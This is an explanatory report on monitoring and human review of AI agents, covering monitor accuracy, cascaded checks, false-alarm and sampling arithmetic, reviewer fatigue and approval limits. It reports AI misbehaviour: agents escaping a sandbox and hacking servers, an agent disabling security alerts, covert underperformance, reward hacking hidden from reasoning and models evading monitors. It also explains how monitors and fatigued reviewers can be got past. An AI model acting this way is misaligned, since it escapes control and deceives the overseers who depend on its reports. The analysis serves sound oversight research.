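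Pramod and colleagues count a monitor as successful only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft. On attacks split up this way, their best monitors gave a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. But all 17 monitor designs they tested were poor at raising the first flag at the right time.

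A monitor can take notes as the session goes on, which takes much less computation than rereading everything. But it may overwrite an early clue before the clue's importance becomes clear. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing monitor of this kind and found that its safety score fell from 78% to 55% as conversations got longer.

Their own system uses two models. One condenses the whole trajectory into a short internal summary, and the other reads the full trajectory with that summary as a guide. Its score fell only from 79% to 76%. On another test, it caught 85% to 89% of unsafe trajectories, depending on the underlying model. Two full readings are still affordable, but the system needs the whole trajectory, so it is better suited to finding harm afterwards than to preventing it.

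### Cheap checks first

The usual way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one on whatever the first check flags. Suppose a firm uses the 1% monitor from the table on every session, and the 95% monitor on the one session in a hundred that the first monitor flags. The second monitor adds just under 1% to the agents' cost, so the two together add about 2%, or somewhat more if the flagged sessions are longer than average.

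OpenAI's internal system, which it outlines in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), has four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each one does:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the agent's model as it runs.
- A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
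- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the conversation with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms for the next layer. It skips the probes for its internal Codex traffic and the training runs of its most capable models, which go straight to the language model.

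Research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind follows the same pattern, using a probe first and a language model second, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Both companies were looking for people misusing a model. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and Google DeepMind's covers cyberattacks.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. The online shop probably rents its model from a provider, so it would need a small language model for the first check instead. Pramod and colleagues found that even a model with two billion parameters was fairly good at detecting attacks split into several requests. It was less reliable on *prompt injection*, in which a web page, email or other tool result contains hidden instructions for the agent. Their best small-model design ranked a harmful session above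 a harmless one 81% of the time, compared with 98% for a model with 27 billion parameters.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose agents run 100 million sessions, and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.001 = about 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. The same monitor would look excellent on a test set where half the sessions were harmful, because 99.9% of its flags would be correct.

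Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on how common harm is. They report the share of harmful sessions a monitor catches while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. That is a fair way to compare monitors, but a 10% false-alarm rate would produce ten million false flags in this example. Their main test of split-up attacks also has only 583 harmless sessions, too few to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%, because at that rate a monitor would be expected to wrongly flag fewer than one of them.

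Changing the threshold may not reduce the false alarms enough. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless sessions, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag those sessions too.

A second stage can remove most of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 1,000 false ones remain, so about one flag in 13 is true. The second stage reads a thousandth of the sessions, so even if it costs 100 times as much per session as the first, it adds only 10% to the monitoring bill.

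The first stage can also be much more sensitive if enough checks follow it. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. A language model then keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, and an investigating agent keeps 90% of the remaining true flags and 1% of the remaining false ones.

| Design | True flags left | False flags left |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 100,000 |
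| The same monitor, then a second stage | 81 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive probe, language model, investigating agent | 80 | 50 |

With the third design, most of the remaining flags are correct, but the system misses 20 of the 100 bad sessions.

The table assumes that errors at each stage are independent, which is optimistic. An agent that tests a company's security as part of its job will look suspicious at every stage. If such work accounts for most of the false flags and the second stage clears only 80% of them, 20,000 will remain instead of 1,000.

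Later stages can't catch a session that the first one missed, so OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. In the example with one monitor, ten bad sessions went unflagged, and a 5% sample has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them. But the sample would contain five million sessions, 50 times as many as the monitor flagged. Sampling works well for discovering a common kind of failure that the probes overlook, but finding a single incident this way takes a lot of review.

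### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

OpenAI's October account describes a system that OpenAI expanded after a serious incident in July 2026. Agents running an internal OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the escape began during security evaluations for which OpenAI had not turned on its monitors.

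OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools.

Outside the company, OpenAI's monitoring is narrower and covers only tool use by models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It covers requests with tools that customers' software sends through the Responses API, but not through Chat Completions. Zero-retention contracts can also limit how much of a session the monitor can check. If the monitor flags something, the system can pause the conversation, but it does not routinely pass the case to OpenAI's staff. The online shop would therefore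 still need its own monitor.

The timing of the checks limits what they can prevent. OpenAI checks its internal Codex traffic and most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and it is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. At the pace of Zhu and colleagues' coding agents, an agent would make about 75 tool calls in 30 minutes. In Pramod and colleagues' split-up attacks, half the harm windows were at most about ten messages long, so a half-hourly check would often come too late.

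Half-hourly checks are more useful against slow incidents. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July, its new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, over 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew about. A better test came in September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

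False alarms still limit how OpenAI uses its alerts. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake somebody at night, according to Diario TI. Alerts from most other work reach people only during office hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

Anthropic publishes more about the number of flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and a separate Anthropic report on the pace of AI development, reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read very few of them. That puts the total at about 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, close to the example above.

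Little's law can be used as a rough check on that total. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If they produced all the transcripts, each transcript would cover an average of three to six minutes of work. This is plausible for a single request, but short for a long coding session. A "transcript" may therefore be only part of a session, and a monitor that reads transcripts one at a time could miss harm spread across several.

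Pistillo and colleagues also calculate from March figures that OpenAI escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories for review. This lower rate doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents behaved better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's figure counts all flags, while OpenAI's counts only the cases that went on to review.

### What monitors have missed

A flag count shows how much a monitor catches, but not how much it misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and rare failures may take a long time to appear. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review that found gaps in OpenAI's coverage.

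Monitors can also read a session and miss what is wrong with it. An agent may deliberately do poor work and hide that it is doing so, a problem OpenAI covers in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (updated November 2026).

This kind of failure is hard to find by reading one session at a time, because a deliberately bad attempt can look like an honest one. Comparing many sessions works better. Suppose an agent completes half of its ordinary tasks but holds back on another kind and completes only 40% of those. With about 390 tasks of each kind, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But somebody has to think to make the comparison, and the two sets of tasks have to be equally difficult.

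An agent can also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts.

### Do monitors share the agents' blind spots?

If an agent and its monitor run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they may make the same mistakes. An argument that convinces the agent that an action is harmless may also convince the monitor. Adding more monitors of the same kind would then help little. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad sessions together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still miss 10% if they overlook the same sessions.

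Giving the monitor evidence that the agent doesn't control can reduce the problem. Network logs, for example, can show that an agent reached the internet even if its own account leaves this out. OpenAI also uses changes in users' moods to find ChatGPT conversations to examine more closely. A language model then checks whether something ChatGPT did caused the change, which can reveal problems that nobody told it to look for.

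Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models when they exploit a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire, which studies and sells tools for understanding the insides of AI models, built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. The probes don't depend on the model admitting to cheating in its written reasoning.

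Some apparent blind spots come from the question the monitor is asked. On prompt injection, Pramod and colleagues' monitors ranked harmful sessions above harmless ones 52% of the time when they judged the content of the conversation, little better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions instead ranked them correctly 99% of the time.

Using a different model for the monitor may help too, but it can mean using a weaker one. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol, which explains part of the advantage. It did not publish the detection rates.

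Training can make the problem worse by teaching models to hide what they are doing. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while leaving any sign of it out of their reasoning. To avoid encouraging such concealment, it doesn't reduce a model's reward when a monitor flags a training sample. In some tests, its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

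A laboratory can measure some of its monitors' blind spots by testing the monitors on sessions it already knows are bad. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also has AI agents search for new ways to make a model misbehave. If a monitor catches every one of 100 known bad sessions, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of similar ones. The result doesn't apply to kinds of misbehaviour that neither the staff nor their agents have thought of.

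## Choosing what people read

IDC forecasts that agents will take 217 billion actions a day in 2029. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take people 603 million hours a day. That would require about 75 million full-time reviewers working seven days a week, or 105 million if they had weekends off.

In ten seconds, a reviewer can glance at an event record but can't follow what the agent was doing. Each tool call in Zhu and colleagues' data added about 1,500 tokens of new text, or about 1,100 words, which would take nearly five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At that pace, the review would need about 2.1 billion people, or about a quarter of the world's population.

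A single project can produce more text than its owners could read. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A computer checked the result, so nobody had to read all the text to know that the answer was right, but the check didn't show what else the agents had done.

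People therefore have to choose what to read. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as allocating attention rather than giving commands.

### How much people read at Anthropic and OpenAI

People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of internal agents' work a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That is roughly one in 2,000 of the 100,000 that the company's monitors flag. Software filters the flags and a model summarises them before they reach a person.

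The share of all transcripts that people read is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total number. If the total is 50 to 100 million a week, as the flag rate implies, people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or one in every one to two million. This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and it combines figures from two company reports that may describe different weeks. Pistillo and colleagues also give a much more cautious figure of "less than 0.01%".

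Staff review only these 50 transcripts for safety, but engineers also check code that agents have written. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this checking now limits the speed of work at Anthropic.

OpenAI's rate of 0.001% to 0.01% is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share. But OpenAI's figure counts coding sessions escalated for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people reviewed.

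If a careful review takes half an hour, one person can review 50 transcripts a week in 25 hours, which is less than a full-time job. Reviewing all 100,000 flags would take about 1,250 people working 40 hours a week, and reviewing 1% of all transcripts would take 6,250 to 12,500.

A small staff can also fall far behind in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, the reviewers would need 100 weeks to review them all. They could no doubt work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

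### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a reviewer picks *n* sessions at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the true share of bad sessions is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest bad rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 50 clean sessions, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the bad rate is below about 6%. That is weak reassurance, because a 5% bad rate would still mean 5 million bad sessions in every 100 million.

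Smaller rates take far more reading to rule out. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 clean sessions, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million. At five minutes a session, reading three million would take 250,000 hours, or well over a century of full-time work for one person.

The formula doesn't apply to Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week, because the company selects them from transcripts it has flagged. The number of problems found in them, even if it were zero, would not show how common problems are across all transcripts.

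The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session. If they notice only half, the limit after 50 apparently clean sessions rises from 6% to 12%.

A different formula gives the chance of finding a problem at all. If people read a random share *f* of sessions and *k* of the sessions are bad, the chance of reading at least one bad session is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share read | 1 bad session | 10 bad sessions | 100 bad sessions | 1,000 bad sessions |
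|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random reading works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during security tests. Anthropic discovered them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old runs. It reviewed 141,006 runs, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, which has been questioning the company.

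If staff had read a random 1% of those runs, they would have had a 3% chance of finding at least one of the three incidents. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read 63%, or about 89,000 runs. The letter also asks whether Anthropic can now confirm that there were no other incidents. Reading a modest sample could not establish that.

### Random, risk-weighted and flag-only reading

Reviewers find more problems if they look where problems are likely. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a month, and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor flags 90 of the bad sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. About 50,000 sessions, including 80 of the bad ones, involve payments or other actions that are hard to undo. The staff have time to read 500 sessions.

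| Method | Where the 500 sessions come from | Bad sessions they can expect to find | What they can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All 1 million sessions | 0.05 | Nothing is out of reach, but they will probably miss anything rare |
| Risk-weighted | The 50,000 risky sessions | 0.8 | Bad sessions in ordinary work |
| Flag-only | The 1,090 flagged sessions | 41 | Anything the monitor missed |

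Reading only flagged sessions finds about 800 times as many bad ones as reading sessions at random, so a company that wants to stop harm should spend most of its reviewers' time on flags. But reviewers can't tell from the flags alone how many bad sessions the monitor missed, because the 90 it caught would look the same whether it had missed ten or 10,000.

To find out how many bad sessions the monitor misses, staff have to read some that it didn't flag. If they read 300 of these at random and find nothing wrong, they can conclude that fewer than about 1% of unflagged sessions are bad. With nearly a million unflagged sessions, there could still be 10,000 misses, so the staff can't tell whether the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions or less than 1%.

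Reading 30,000 unflagged sessions would bring the limit down to 100 misses, but it would take about 2,500 hours. People can therefore find out that a monitor is failing badly by reading sessions, but they can hardly ever show that it is very good. It would take people less time to have a stronger model read a large random sample of unflagged sessions, as OpenAI does, and then read only the ones it finds suspicious. The estimate then depends on how much the stronger model misses.

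Some random reading is still worthwhile because a monitor can fail completely without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure. From May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors giving feedback on Anthropic's models had access to a version that ran without the company's filters for dangerous biology. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious chats.

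These were mostly conversations rather than agents' work, but the same thing could happen with any monitor. Staff who read only flagged chats would have had nothing to read, and could easily have assumed that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who regularly compared a few random transcripts with the monitor's records might have noticed that the records were missing.

A company can also combine the three methods and still estimate the total number of bad sessions, as long as every session has some chance of selection and the company knows that chance. Each bad session that reviewers find counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection). For example, if reviewers read 10% of payment sessions and find three bad ones, those represent about 30. If they read 0.1% of the other sessions and find one bad one, it represents about 1,000.

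The estimated total is 1,030, but nearly all of it comes from a single session. If the reviewers had not picked that session, they would have estimated 30. A company should therefore treat such totals as rough until it has found several bad sessions in each group.

### Testing the reviewers

Companies test their monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

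Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding known problems among agents' real work, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and counting how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether its officers spot them. Clinical laboratories have to test samples whose correct results the evaluators already know.

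A company can use the results to correct its sampling estimates. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted problems, they probably notice about 80% of similar ones. Finding no problems in 50 sessions would then rule out a rate of bad sessions above 7.5%, rather than 6%. This correction is likely to be too small, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test, and because real problems may be harder to recognise than invented ones.

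### What happens when reviewers get tired

Asking people to check more actions can make them check each one less carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave uncertain actions a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

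The reviewer's reliability depended on how many actions had already come in:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the reviewer can do before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 70% at the 40th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
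|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in real people, and the result follows almost directly from the curve. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly among the 125, a reviewer with C = 25 who saw everything would let 52% of them through under the formula alone, close to the 57% in the simulation.

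For other companies, the best share of actions to send to people is probably much lower than two-thirds. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, whereas most actions in ordinary work are harmless.

The simulated reviewer also never rests or hands over to a colleague. If two people split the 125 actions evenly, they would let through about 23% of evenly spread dangerous actions under the same formula, instead of 52%. Extra reviews do harm only if they come before a dangerous action. A company can therefore reduce the effect of fatigue by reviewing the riskiest actions first, limiting the length of shifts and hiring more reviewers.

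An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a system that sent 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until after about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both systems let the attack through about 80% of the time.

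Even fresh reviewers may disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It called 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. Although these were not human judgments, a company that plans to count bad sessions should first check whether its reviewers agree on what counts as one.

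### How developers check agents' work

Software developers have more experience overseeing agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They relied instead on signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through did not work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

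Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote lists of things the agent must never delete, or ran it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anything important. They also agreed on a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces, which made the results easier to check.

Afterwards, the developers read the code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One developer, working on a larger system, read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reading was slow because the developers hadn't written the code, and when an agent fixed one mistake they often felt they had to check everything again.

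To save time, they used several shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Relying on tests can be reasonable if a person has written or checked them. Trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject is riskier, because nobody can catch its mistakes. One developer ran the same request through two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agents with similar training may make the same mistake.

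The interviews cover a small group that mostly gave agents short tasks, so they can't show how common these habits are. Agents now work for much longer at a time, which makes live watching even less practical but also removes one reason the developers felt they could skip it.

A company could also judge its reviews by results, such as the share of code changes that it later reverts. If agents doubled the number of changes and this share stayed the same, the number of reverted changes would double without any obvious drop in quality. The measure would also miss hidden security flaws, because a company reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem.

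### Is human review becoming nominal?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users who have approved many harmless requests from agents stop reading them closely. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view. As agents take over more of the work, users lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. If developers then train new models on these users' approvals, the models may learn from careless judgments.

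Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make users think, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them regular practice at the underlying work. Their paper makes an argument without running an experiment, and some of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. It also draws on the developer interviews, and Passi worked on both papers, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

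Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option in a decision. The people working with it chose that option 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. If the agent did change their minds, a company could record human approval for a decision the agent had effectively made.

The case for selective review is that a dangerous agent would leave many traces, and reviewers need to find only one. Zvi reads Anthropic's August risk report as arguing that a model would have to think a great deal about a catastrophe to cause one, and that the monitors would catch it at least once. The arithmetic supports the claim about monitors. If an agent's plan left signs in 50 transcripts and a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰,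 or over 99%.

But people at Anthropic read only one flag in 2,000. On average the monitor would flag five of the 50 transcripts, so if people chose flags at random, the chance of reading any of the five would be about 0.25%. If the software that filters the flags always put the most serious ones at the top, the chance could be close to 100%.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the most serious flags reach a person who recognises the problem. Anthropic has not extensively tested the summaries or the human review, which are the last steps. Zvi also doubts that dangerous reasoning would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate. Selective review could be enough in principle, but the companies have not yet published evidence that their own review is enough.

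### Requiring approval before irreversible acts

A company can make an agent wait for a person's approval before it does something irreversible. Reading the transcript afterward wouldn't recover money the agent had sent to a thief, for example. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, irreversible actions made up 0.8% of tool calls. If the same share applied to IDC's forecast, people would have to give about 1.7 billion approvals a day.

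Those approvals would keep 600,000 people busy full-time at ten seconds each, or 3.6 million at a minute each. The work could be shared among the people responsible for the agents rather than given to a central team. Each agent would need fewer than two approvals a day, so someone responsible for ten agents would receive about 17 requests a day.

Approval helps only if the person checks something the agent could have got wrong. For example, the online shop's chat agent was tricked by a message into approving refunds for shoes that nobody had returned. A manager who saw only "Refund £45, within limit" would probably have approved it too. If the request had also shown whether the warehouse had received the shoes, the manager could have spotted the trick. The shop could also leave that check to ordinary software and ask a person only when the records disagreed.

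Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review also use a model to judge actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. This saves users from constant interruptions, but such a system can stop only the actions that somebody has told it to treat as risky.

A few decisions may be too important to leave to AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, deploying a new model or weakening the monitoring of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

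### Limiting permissions and making actions reversible

Limits on an agent's actions work even if nobody reads its logs. If the shop's refund agent could pay out no more than £1,000 a day, the trick could not have cost the shop more than £31,000 in December, however many customers used it. A limit that low might delay genuine refunds in a busy week, so the shop would need someone who could raise it.

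Technical limits can fail, and agents with strong hacking skills have already got around some of them. These limits are most reliable when they deny the agent the means to do harm. For example, withholding a payment key prevents payments more reliably than giving the agent the key and telling it not to use it.

People can also review the environments agents work in instead of each session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk environments will stay paused until staff have reviewed them by hand. One careful review of an environment can prevent the same problem in every later session there, although reviewers can't predict everything an agent will try.

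Finally, a company can give itself time to undo mistakes. It can keep deleted files for a month, hold outgoing emails for an hour, or test new code on a copy of the system before customers use it. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice a problem and act on it.

Stopping a run can take longer than getting a person to look at it. In OpenAI's September incident, a person was looking at the case within about 18 minutes, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. In that time, one agent working at the pace of Zhu and colleagues' coding agents would make about 375 tool calls. A one-hour hold on outgoing messages would have expired before anyone stopped the run, but a four-hour hold would have been enough.

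Most reviews are slower than that. Anthropic's staff almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, so a company that relied on similar reviews would have to keep actions reversible for at least a week. This is easy for deleted files and code changes, but few customers would wait an extra week for a refund.
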